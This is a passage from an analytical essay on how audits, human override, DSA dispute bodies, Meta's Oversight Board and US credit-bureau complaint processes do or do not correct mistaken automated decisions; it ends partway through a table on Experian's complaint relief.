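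In Brazil the courts seem to have mattered more. Since 2003 the federal comptroller's office has chosen municipalities by public lottery, sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors to examine how they spent federal money, and published the reports online. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities that had been audited before with others facing their first audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities. This is a relative fall, so the effect is smaller than Olken's eight percentage points. An audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%. The paper's economic model attributes 72% of the fall in corruption to mayors' fear of legal consequences. That share depends on the model's assumptions, while the increase in legal action was estimated directly from the data.

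News of an audit also travelled. Where there were local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced a municipality's own corruption by 7.5%.

The most important result for AI systems may be that the Brazilian audits did not reduce mismanagement. A mayor who fears prosecution can stop stealing, but he may still not know how to run a programme properly. When software mistakenly counts repaid debts, the problem is closer to mismanagement than to theft. The threat of punishment might make a bank look for the fault, but someone still has to find and repair it.

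### Dependence on other people's power

The main objection to this position is that a reviewer without power has to rely on someone else's. The Brazilian auditors had prosecutors behind them, and many ombudsmen have a parliament. Without such backing, a review may achieve much less. Sokoni, in *Internal Enforcement Mechanisms of a Governmental Ombudsman*, points out that an ombudsman who is appointed by the government and reports to it can get decisions carried out only with its consent. A bank's internal auditor is in much the same position.

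Supporters reply that a formal veto depends on other people too. In Olken's villages, the builders received their money in three instalments, and could not get the second or third until an open village meeting had approved their accounts. But only 30 to 50 people attended, mostly members of the village elite, and the village head normally issued the invitations. When Olken had hundreds of extra invitations distributed, attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending did not fall measurably on average. Audits reduced missing spending more than the extra attendance did, even though the auditors could not stop a payment and the meetings could. However, *Monitoring Corruption*, a reanalysis by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), found that wider participation did substantially reduce losses in villages that had no audit.

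The reply shows that a veto can fail, but not that the two kinds of power are equal. If a bank ignores a binding order to reconsider the woman's application, she can ask a court to enforce the order. If it ignores advice, she has to prove that the refusal itself was unlawful, and a mistaken refusal may still be lawful.

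## The case that human override is itself a weak safeguard

Both sides so far assume that the reviewer will recognise a mistaken refusal, and they disagree about what she should be able to do next. A third group doubts that she will recognise it. If the loan officer misses the repaid debt, the applicant is no better off under an override than under an audit, so the choice between the two matters less than either side supposes.

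Governments mostly act as if human override works. Spatola (2026) observed in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each automated decision, is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

### Better software needs a better reviewer

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the system is working. The EDPS quotes her account of this irony of automation at length.

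In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by oversight researchers, describes a hypothetical hospital whose diagnostic software is right about 90% of patients while its doctors are right about 80%. If the software and the doctor make mistakes independently, both will be right about 72% of patients, only the software about 18%, only the doctor about 8%, and neither about 2%. A doctor who could tell exactly when to overrule the software would raise accuracy from 90% to 98%, while one who always insisted on her own diagnosis would lower it to 80%. When only one of them is right, it is the software more than twice as often as the doctor, so her confidence in her own diagnosis is a poor guide to when she should overrule the software.

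The loan example has the same problem. With 5% of refusals wrong, the reviewer's false-alarm rate had to stay below about 3.2% for her overrides to reduce errors. If the bank improves its software until 1% of refusals are wrong, that limit falls to about 0.6%.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case for this position in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Of the 41 policies he surveyed, some restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others let an agency use an algorithm as long as an official can disregard it. The most demanding call for meaningful involvement by someone who understands the system and doesn't simply defer to it.

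Green first claims that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can do the oversight asked of them. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having an official glance at each case. Even an official with real discretion may defer to the software, or overrule it when it was right. Requiring meaningful involvement does not make reviewers better at spotting errors. Much of the evidence for this comes from experiments, but Green has also given the practical reason that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, in comments summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

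Second, he claims that ineffective oversight does harm because it legitimises algorithms that an agency could not otherwise defend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court called the tool "merely one tool available to a court" and stressed that judges could reject parts of its assessment. If judges can't tell which parts to reject, that power does little to protect defendants, but it still helps make the tool acceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work.

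The second claim is harder to establish than the first. The Wisconsin court might have allowed COMPAS without discussing discretion, and agencies adopt algorithms for many reasons, including cost. There is better evidence that involving a human reassures the public. According to In-Mind, a growing number of studies find that people are more comfortable with AI decisions when a human takes part, but evidence that the human reduces the risks remains limited.

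### Why officials leave their authority unused

The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight that it considers too optimistic, including that operators always have meaningful authority to override the system. Operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. They may also feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles complex or specialised data.

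In lending, that fear would be rational. If an officer grants a loan against the software's advice and the borrower defaults, the bank can see the mistake and trace it to her. If she lets a wrongful refusal stand, the bank will probably never find out, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay.

Two related assumptions are that operators know what they are supposed to do and want to do it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system, but management set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed them without proper review. Such targets could have much the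 same effect as the Polish managers' ban on overrides.

However, low override rates do not prove that reviewers have stopped exercising judgment. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. A perfect reviewer of the bank's refusals would also agree with 95% of them. To tell whether the police were judging well, the auditors would need to know which recommendations were wrong.

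### The moral crumple zone

An overseer who does nothing can still be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

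Elish's most instructive case is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and less than five minutes later the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made a basic mistake by raising the nose during a stall. But two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbus aircraft, and the controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Certification rules also shaped who got the blame, because they treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. This autopilot met that standard, so the pilot was the only part of the system that could be said to have failed.

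*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a similar criticism of British and EU law. It classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, finds that the causes are often outside the human's control, and asks lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating" the person in the loop.

But operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the software and its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the publicity, which left time for proper inquiries. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents, and writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. A wrongly refused loan seldom makes the news, so the idea fits lending less well than aviation.

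### When the combination is worse than either part

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that adding a person to an automated system can combine human slowness and bias with the machine's inflexibility. People are usually added because they understand context and can make exceptions to rules, while machines are fast and consistent. They call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide up work. They object that joining the two changes how both behave. The person has to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens, which people do badly, and the person's skills fade from lack of use.

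In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain had put it in manual mode, which is roughly how an override is meant to be used. He did not know that manual mode removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control to one another without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

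The three authors disagree about how far to trust algorithms, and they take no position on whether a person should be in the loop. They want regulators to decide what the person is there to do, and then to regulate the whole system, including its screens, training and staffing. They say regulators already do this for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

### Oversight by institutions

Green would shift the main safeguard from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using any algorithm for that kind of decision, and show evidence that any proposed human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. Some uses would be prohibited from the start. The EDPS likewise thinks organisations should reject emotion recognition in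 recruitment outright rather than rely on reviewers to correct it.

An agency can test its reviewers on planted errors to show that oversight works. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener at once whether she caught them. A bank could do the same by slipping refusals it knows to be wrong into an officer's queue. A few dozen would be enough to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 20%. But planted errors don't measure false alarms, which decided whether the override helped in the loan example. The bank would also need many hundreds of refusals it knows to be correct to tell a false-alarm rate of 5% from the break-even rate of 3.2%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, or the test won't show how well officers catch real errors.

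The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose ideas the EDPS summarises, proposes institutional rules based on distrust of reviewers. Overseers would serve limited terms, several people would share important decisions, and the organisation would publish the results of its tests.

The final element is a power to withdraw the whole system, and Michigan's experience shows why it matters. The state's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, often without any human involvement. As Crootof and colleagues recount, a later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap. At a 93% error rate, even a reviewer who rejected accusations at random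 would have done more good than harm. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. Under Green's approach, the state would instead have asked whether the agency should be using the software at all.

Institutions can fail too. An agency that wants an algorithm will write a favourable justification for it, and the members of the public who review it may know less about the algorithm than the officials who use it. The approach also suits governments better than banks. Banks have no electorate to ask, so a regulator would have to approve their software on the public's behalf.

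Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that, because automation performs well in fields such as health care and transport, the law should sometimes take the human out of the loop. Green's proposal could also lead to removing the human if an agency showed that its software was acceptable but could not show that reviewers improved its decisions.

### Deterrence, unusual cases and workload

Even a rarely used override could do some good by deterring carelessness. A bank that expects an officer to reverse its bad refusals has a reason to test its software first, much as Indonesian village officials stole less once they knew that auditors were coming. But those officials were certain to be audited. The reviewer in the loan example sees 20% of refusals and catches 60% of the wrong ones among them, and so catches only 12% of the bank's wrong refusals overall. The EDPS also warns of the opposite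 effect, that organisations may skimp on testing because they expect reviewers to catch the faults.

The override is easier to defend when the software did not anticipate a person's circumstances. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can correct it even if she is less accurate than the program on average. Average performance figures can hide this benefit. Another assumption on the EDPS's list is that the software will detect unusual cases and hand them over, but it can't be relied on to do so. The patient or applicant therefore needs some way to raise the missing fact herself. An officer who used her override only in response to such facts would also have fewer opportunities to overturn correct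 decisions.

Some reasons for involving a person are unrelated to accuracy. One is the belief that a machine's decision about someone's life treats her as an object, and that she is owed a human decision-maker. Evidence about error rates cannot refute this belief, but an officer who spends ten seconds on a file also shows the applicant little respect.

The remaining reply is that critics blame human nature for problems caused by bad working conditions. The Polish job-centre advisers had heavy workloads and screens that made it hard to judge whether the algorithm had classified someone correctly. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers more time and clearer interfaces, and showing them examples of the system's failures during training, which research suggests can reduce automation bias. The reply is a fair criticism of any argument that treats overworked reviewers as typical. But Green thinks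 that training and design can improve oversight only up to a point, and Bainbridge's irony would remain even in a well-run office. Better conditions are also expensive. If an officer has 200 refusals a day and time to study 20, the bank would need nine more officers to study them all, and it presumably bought the software to avoid hiring more staff.

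## Content moderation: do platforms follow rulings they may ignore?

Defenders of explanation-only oversight expect organisations to act on sound findings even when they are free to reject them. We can now check this against thousands of social media cases. Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has let people challenge a platform's decision about a post or an account before an independent body whose rulings the platform may decline to follow. Early figures range from high compliance to almost none.

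### Three layers of review

In December 2025 a photographer from Czechia complained that Facebook had taken down an artistic nude, although its blurring met the platform's rules. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, includes the case in its *Transparency Report* (2026). The DSA (in the text published by the Council of the EU) gives someone in the photographer's position three kinds of help short of going to court.

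Article 17 requires the platform to give the user a statement of reasons. The platform must say what it did to the post, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or house rule it applied, and why the post broke it. It must also explain how to challenge the decision.

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not leave it to software alone. The staff can therefore override the original decision, but they work for the company that made it.

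Article 21 lets the user go to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. Both sides must engage with the body in good faith, but it has no power "to impose a binding settlement". In the photographer's case, Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did so in March 2026, though the law did not require it to.

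Under the DSA, only a court is both independent of the platform and able to reverse its decisions. The European Commission's 2020 draft would have bound platforms to the rulings of outside bodies, but the member states' governments had that removed. The lawyer Daniel Holznagel had argued against the draft in Verfassungsblog's *The Digital Services Act wants you to “sue” Facebook over content decisions* (2021). He wrote that a body that can bind a company without its consent is in effect a court, and that the draft gave platforms no right to contest its rulings before a real one. He also doubted that anyone could build a tribunal that was impartial, expert and cheap. He wanted faster court proceedings with capped costs, since suing a platform in Germany put roughly €3,000 to €5,000 at risk.

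Platforms make nearly all corrections through their own internal reviews. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions internally over two years. Platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. Outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. That is very roughly one outside dispute for every 23,000 internal ones, though the periods and platforms don't match exactly.

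We can't judge the complaints staff's accuracy from the 30% reversal rate, because the Commission doesn't report how many reversals were right or how many of the other 115 million complaints deserved to succeed. There were about 226,000 complaints a day across all platforms, so many of the reviews were probably quick. Still, no outside reviewer could have corrected mistakes on this scale by writing to the platforms about each one.

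The Commission adds that outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed, "restoring content and accounts". But a platform that loses a dispute may leave the post down, so the rulings alone don't show that content was restored.

### What an explanation does by itself

A user who receives a statement of reasons and takes the matter no further has purely explanation-only oversight. The DSA's duty to explain has not guaranteed good explanations. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the German regulator for the DSA, received more than 2,000 complaints about possible breaches in 2025. Most concerned inadequate reasons for platforms' decisions or hard-to-use systems for reporting illegal content. The regulator forwarded the majority to its Irish counterpart because the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland. The complaints are so few next to 165 million that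 they are weak evidence of how common poor explanations are.

The best-known field study of explanations, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* by Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert (2019), predates the DSA. It analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run each community and do not always explain removals. Where moderators explained their removals, users had lower odds of a later removal. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2024), by Jhaver and two other colleagues, studied two large Reddit communities and found that people who saw someone else receive an explanation later posted more than similar users who had not.

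Those are real benefits of teaching people the rules. But a user whose post broke no rule may also learn to avoid the subject, and that would count as a success in the study. The moderators also chose when to explain, so the users who got explanations may have differed from those who didn't. Neither study measured whether explanations led moderators to restore posts they had removed by mistake, which an overseer would want to know. Under the DSA, explanations probably help most by making complaints possible. The photographer could point to the blurring only after learning that Facebook had applied its nudity rule.

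### How often platforms comply

The most detailed compliance figures come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and three colleagues, reports the body's 2025 results. Two of the five work for User Rights, and the other three work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and compliance advice.

User Rights measures its effectiveness in two ways. The post or account ended up as User Rights thought it should in 64.9% of cases overall, including nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. The person who complained got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

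Neither figure alone measures uptake. The first includes disputes in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which left nothing to change. The second counts people who lost their case as failures, even if they deserved to lose. If both figures cover the same disputes, they can be combined to estimate uptake.

In 13 of every 100 disputes with Meta, the outcome matched the view of User Rights. Fewer than 7 of the 100 complainants got what they wanted, so User Rights must have agreed with Meta in at least 6 of the 13. Meta did not follow the ruling in the other 87. User Rights therefore thought the complainant should win in roughly 94 disputes, and Meta put right fewer than 7 of them, or about 7% at most. The same calculation for TikTok gives 69 out of 79, or about 87%.

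Many of these corrections came before any ruling. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform and asks it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was above half at one platform and around 2% at another. An outside body that cannot bind platforms can evidently get many mistakes corrected by asking a willing company to review its decision.

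TikTok and Meta are subject to the same law, so the outside body's lack of power to enforce its rulings cannot explain the gap between them. The companies may receive different kinds of complaint, one may have better systems for handling disputes, or their policies may differ. A user's chance of redress depends heavily on which company made the mistake, and enforceable rulings would presumably narrow that difference.

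TikTok's good record may not extend to every kind of dispute either. Appeals Centre Europe considered more than 1,000 complaints from three civil-society groups in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium about posts, mostly alleged hate speech, that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had left online. It ruled against the platform in 68% of them, or about 700 cases, but knows of only "a handful" of these rulings that any platform carried out. In the rest, the platforms rejected the ruling or did not answer. The Centre says it still gets no consistent data on implementation, so it may have missed some, but it would need to have missed hundreds to change this result much.

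This is far below the rates ombudsmen achieve, such as 91% among Scottish health bodies. Two of the four routes by which a finding can change a decision, publicity and the threat of enforcement, seem weaker here. A platform that ignores a ruling about one post will seldom face further questions about it, whereas a health board that refuses has to justify itself to people who can act against it.

Under the DSA, a platform that loses a dispute pays all the outside body's fees, which are capped at the body's costs. The platform owes the same amount whether or not it then restores the post, so the fee gives it a reason to make fewer mistakes or settle early, but not to follow the ruling.

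If Meta were as discerning as the discerning lender in the loan example, its 7% uptake would mean that more than nine in ten of the rulings against it were wrong. Some of those rulings do rest on very little evidence, as shown below. Meta can't make that objection to the civil-society rulings, because the Centre had looked at every one of those posts. The Centre may have misread some of them, since hate speech is a matter of judgement, but it was applying the platforms' own rules.

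*The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) makes the best case for non-binding rulings. Thomas Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, argues that its decisions reveal patterns even when platforms ignore them individually. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and it lists carrying out dispute bodies' decisions as one way to do so. The Centre has therefore sent its hate-speech cases to the board of national regulators that works with the Commission. If the Commission treated persistent refusal as evidence of a breach, ignoring rulings could become expensive. Hughes does not report that this has happened, and he concedes that the posts are still up in the vast majority of the civil-society cases.

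### Rulings without evidence

Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. It upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 disputes and overturned it in 1,714. In the remaining 7,378, or 72%, it never saw the content and made a "default decision" in the user's favour, which it may do if a platform sends nothing within 30 days.

How often this happened varied by type of dispute. The figure for suspended accounts in the table comes from subtracting the other defaults from the total.

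| What the user challenged | Decisions after seeing the content | Default decisions | Platform overturned, where the Centre saw the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post left online | over 2,100 | about 1,100 | 63% |
| A post removed | nearly 600 | about 1,200 | 52% |
| An account suspended | under 150 | about 5,000 | 35% |

If a platform has left a post up, the Centre can open the link and read it. If the platform has removed the post, the Centre normally has to ask the platform for it. For a suspended account, the Centre needs the last post that broke the rules, which the user may not be able to identify. The share of default decisions rises as the Centre depends more on the platform it is reviewing, from about a third for posts left up to about two thirds for removed posts and about 97% for suspended accounts.

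A court can order a party to produce a document, and if the party refuses, it can issue a ruling that has consequences. The Centre can't order a platform to produce a post. It can only issue a default decision, which costs the platform a fee and nothing else, so the platform has little to lose by staying silent. The platform can also easily justify ignoring a default decision, because nobody outside the company has examined the post. Because the Centre can't demand evidence, it lacks the information it would need to persuade anyone.

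User Rights has the same problem. In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the content, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the complainant. Its rulings against Meta may be less informed than the compliance figures suggest, although a platform that withheld the evidence has little ground to object.

Unwillingness is only part of the explanation. Some platforms told the Centre that they could not find the post in question. Eder and colleagues note that platforms can struggle to trace their own decisions from start to finish. They also note that another dispute body said a complicated sign-up process had hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. YouTube at first sent the Centre nothing, so the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. A spokesperson told reporters, in a story carried by Black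 Belt News Network, that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content. A legal power to demand evidence would not have solved the privacy problem, though it might have made both sides settle it sooner.

Simply making default decisions binding would also be unwise. When the Centre did see the content behind a suspension, it sided with the platform 65% of the time. If the unseen cases were similar, about 3,250 of the 5,000 default decisions would restore accounts that the platforms had been right to suspend. The Centre saw the content in only a few cases, which may not be typical, so the true number could be quite different. Binding defaults would also give platforms a strong reason to send the Centre the post, which would do more good than the rulings themselves and leave the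 Centre with fewer defaults to issue.

### Binding and advisory power at the Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board allows a comparison of binding and advisory oversight within one company. Meta created and funds the Board, which hears appeals from users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must comply with the Board's rulings on individual posts, but when the Board recommends a policy change, Meta only has to respond publicly within 60 days.

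The Oversight Board's binding power reaches very few of the people who appeal to it. According to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. It picks cases that raise wider questions.

The Board's advice appears to do better. The Board reports that 74% of the 317 recommendations it had made since 2021 have been implemented, are in progress or cover work that Meta says it already does. This is not a compliance rate, because recommendations for work Meta already does have changed nothing, and those in progress may never be finished. The Board does ask Meta for proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented.

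In an appendix to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta lists the status of 89 recommendations. It classes 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and plans no further updates on the other 2. Less than a quarter were complete, but this isn't a success rate for the Board's whole history. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to the report, so the list must leave out most of them, presumably including many that Meta finished earlier.

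Even so, the recommendations that Meta did adopt have affected far more posts than the binding rulings. In 2022 the Board considered a video of a sexual assault on a woman in India, and how to treat such footage when people share it to draw attention to abuse. The ruling applied to one post, but the Board also recommended an exception to Meta's policy. In three months from December 2024, Meta identified more than 15,000 posts that met the new criteria, some of which it would previously have removed.

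Another recommendation led Meta to let people avoid a first penalty by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million users started it within three months in early 2025, and over 80% finished. Well over 2 million people therefore avoided a penalty, more than any panel could have ruled on individually.

Meta decides how far the Board's binding rulings extend beyond the original post. Under the Board's charter, the company considers whether it is technically and operationally feasible to apply a ruling to identical posts in a parallel context. The ruling does not cover a post that makes the same point in different words. In practice, the Board influences similar posts mostly through its advice.

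Meta chooses which advice to take, and some of what it adopted may have been easy to implement or already planned. The measured effects are also hard to attribute to the policy changes. After Meta relaxed its near-blanket ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", for people it lists as dangerous, the Board's data team found a 19.5% rise in the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word. The team compared the months before and after the change, and the news also changed over that period.

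Meta can also rewrite the rules that the Board interprets. The Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but it can only advise on policy changes, even when they affect billions of users. In January 2025, Meta dropped several restrictions on insults aimed at women and gay people and said it would stop scanning proactively for less severe violations. Mark Zuckerberg blamed the old approach for "too many mistakes", but the company published no error rates. The Board responded in April with 17 recommendations (The Star, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025).

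### Selected cases, interested parties and missing data

None of these figures measures how often platforms get decisions wrong. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions it could examine, but these cases came from people who felt wronged enough to complain. The three civil-society groups were also looking for bad cases, partly to document failures.

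Most of the people who publish the numbers have something to gain from them. Users choose which dispute body to approach, so a body with a reputation for siding with platforms would soon run short of cases. Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, and that trust's money comes from Meta. This may have given the Centre a motive to flatter Meta, but there is no sign that it has done so. The Oversight Board needs Meta to renew its funding after 2027, and both have reason to present the arrangement as a success. *Rights without reach* (2025) comes from outside the system. Its publisher, HateAid, a campaign group against online abuse, reported illegal posts to the largest platforms and pursued complaints and out-of-court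 disputes over them. It found serious deficiencies, but it chose the posts itself and campaigns for stricter enforcement.

The DSA already requires platforms to publish the number of disputes, their outcomes and the share in which they implemented the body's decision. The two measures from User Rights show that a single percentage isn't enough. For each ruling, researchers would need to know whether the body saw the content, who won, what the platform did and when, and the reason for any refusal. MLex's *EU online content dispute bodies should increase transparency, expert panel says* (2025) reports that an academic board advising User Rights has asked dispute bodies to publish anonymised decisions and go beyond raw statistics.

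With such records, independent reviewers could take a random sample of rulings and judge the posts afresh, without knowing which rulings the platform had followed. That would give separate uptake rates for sound and mistaken objections, and show whether a platform that refuses most rulings is refusing mainly the mistaken ones. Reviewers could also search for close copies of a disputed post and check whether the platform treated them differently after the ruling.

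Someone would have to vary binding power to learn what it adds. A platform could agree to be bound by the rulings in a randomly chosen half of its disputes, with both sides knowing from the start whether the ruling would be binding. If the platform sent the missing posts much more often in the binding disputes, where a default decision would count against it, the difference would show how much evidence reviewers now lose because they cannot give orders.

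## Credit: what happens to disputes when the reviewer cannot order a correction

Nobody has run that trial on lenders, but something similar happened in American credit reporting in 2025. Credit bureaus collect people's borrowing records and sell them to lenders, and a federal regulator forwards consumers' complaints to the bureaus. That year, the regulator dropped much of its enforcement work. Consumers kept filing complaints, and the three largest bureaus began to treat those complaints very differently.

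### Reasons without reconsideration

If the woman with the repaid debt lived in the United States, the bank would have to explain its refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons for its decision or tell her that she can ask for them. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the credit bureau that supplied it and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes in it. The lender does not have to reconsider her application.

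The reason can be as brief as "delinquent past or present credit obligations", a phrase from the government's sample form. She would need the credit report to find out which debt the bank meant.

We know very little about whether these notices lead lenders to change their decisions. There seem to be no public figures on how many refused applicants ask a lender to reconsider, or how many of them then get the loan. There is much more evidence about the next step, a dispute with the credit bureau.

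### The path of a dispute

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described this process when it sued the credit bureau Experian in January 2025. According to the CFPB's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), Experian typically handles more than a million disputes a month.

Suppose the woman's Experian report shows her old debt as unpaid. She can dispute the entry by post, by phone or online, and attach a bank statement that shows the payment. An Experian agent decides whether her documents are conclusive enough to correct the file straight away, as happens in a minority of disputes. Otherwise, Experian has five business days to notify the lender that supplied the information and pass on everything relevant.

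Experian sends the lender a one-page electronic form with a three-digit code for the type of dispute, sometimes adding a short description or the woman's documents. The lender reviews the form and uses a two-digit code to tell Experian whether to keep, change or delete the entry. The two companies usually have no other contact about the dispute. Experian must finish within 30 days unless it gets an extension, and then has five business days to send her the result in writing.

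By law, Experian must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. It therefore has an override over its own files and does not need the lender's consent to use it. But if Experian applies whatever code the lender sends back, the lender, which the woman accuses of making the mistake, has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

Even a successful dispute wouldn't get a refused applicant the loan, because the bank would not have to reopen its decision. She would have to apply again.

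### The suit against Experian

The CFPB alleges that Experian routinely accepted lenders' answers without question. Some answers were plainly impossible, such as an overdue balance larger than the total debt, or a first missed payment a month after the borrower had paid everything off. In some of these cases, according to the suit, Experian used preset rules to alter the data to make it look consistent, without asking the lender which figure was right. The CFPB also alleges that Experian gave no weight to documents such as settlement agreements, and did not check bankruptcy court records that could have settled some disputes cheaply.

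The suit also says that Experian sometimes gave lenders the wrong reason for a dispute. When a consumer disputed an account by phone or post because she had paid it, Experian used the code for "Claims account closed". A lender could truthfully confirm that the account was closed without checking whether she had repaid it.

Corrections did not always last, either. If a lender deleted a disputed debt and later sold it to a debt collector, the collector could report it again, because Experian's checks stopped only the original lender from doing so.

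Experian called the suit "completely without merit" and said it investigates "every consumer dispute thoroughly", according to ProPublica (2026). The CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, records that the court dismissed parts of two earlier versions of the suit, mostly because of time limits. In October 2025 the court refused to dismiss a third version, which still includes the claim about lenders' answers. In January 2026 it struck out some of Experian's defences. The two sides were then still gathering evidence, and the court had not decided whether the allegations were true.

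A regulator's lawsuit presents only one side, but figures from another credit bureau make its general account plausible. ProPublica reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million entries. That is about 220,000 entries per worker, or one every half minute of a normal working year. Software presumably handled many of them, and TransUnion says it has since added staff. Still, a worker with half a minute per entry could do little more than accept the lender's answer.

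### Complaints with a regulator behind them

A consumer who cannot resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company without deciding who is right. The company has 15 days to respond, or 60 if it needs longer. It then reports whether it closed the complaint with relief, such as a corrected credit report, or only with an explanation, and the CFPB publishes the outcome. The complaint system therefore has no more formal power than a non-binding finding, and arguably less, because nobody outside the company makes a finding.

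The CFPB can also sue, and companies' responses have changed over time. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB* (2022) reports that the three large credit bureaus gave relief on nearly 25% of the complaints the CFPB examined from 2019, but on under 2% of those from 2021. The CFPB criticised them publicly in January 2022. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that a year later the CFPB found they were giving relief more often and writing more individual responses.

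That recovery suggests that publicity from a regulator with the power to sue can work without a binding order. But a sympathetic government was evidently not enough to keep relief high. Relief was lowest in 2021, when the Biden administration, which supported the CFPB, was in office for nearly the whole year.

In February 2025 Russell Vought, a White House official, became the CFPB's acting director and ordered the agency to stop nearly all its work. ProPublica compared how the three credit bureaus responded to complaints before and after the change.

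| Credit bureau | Position with the CFPB in 2025 | Relief on complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Experian | Sued in January, case still active | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 |
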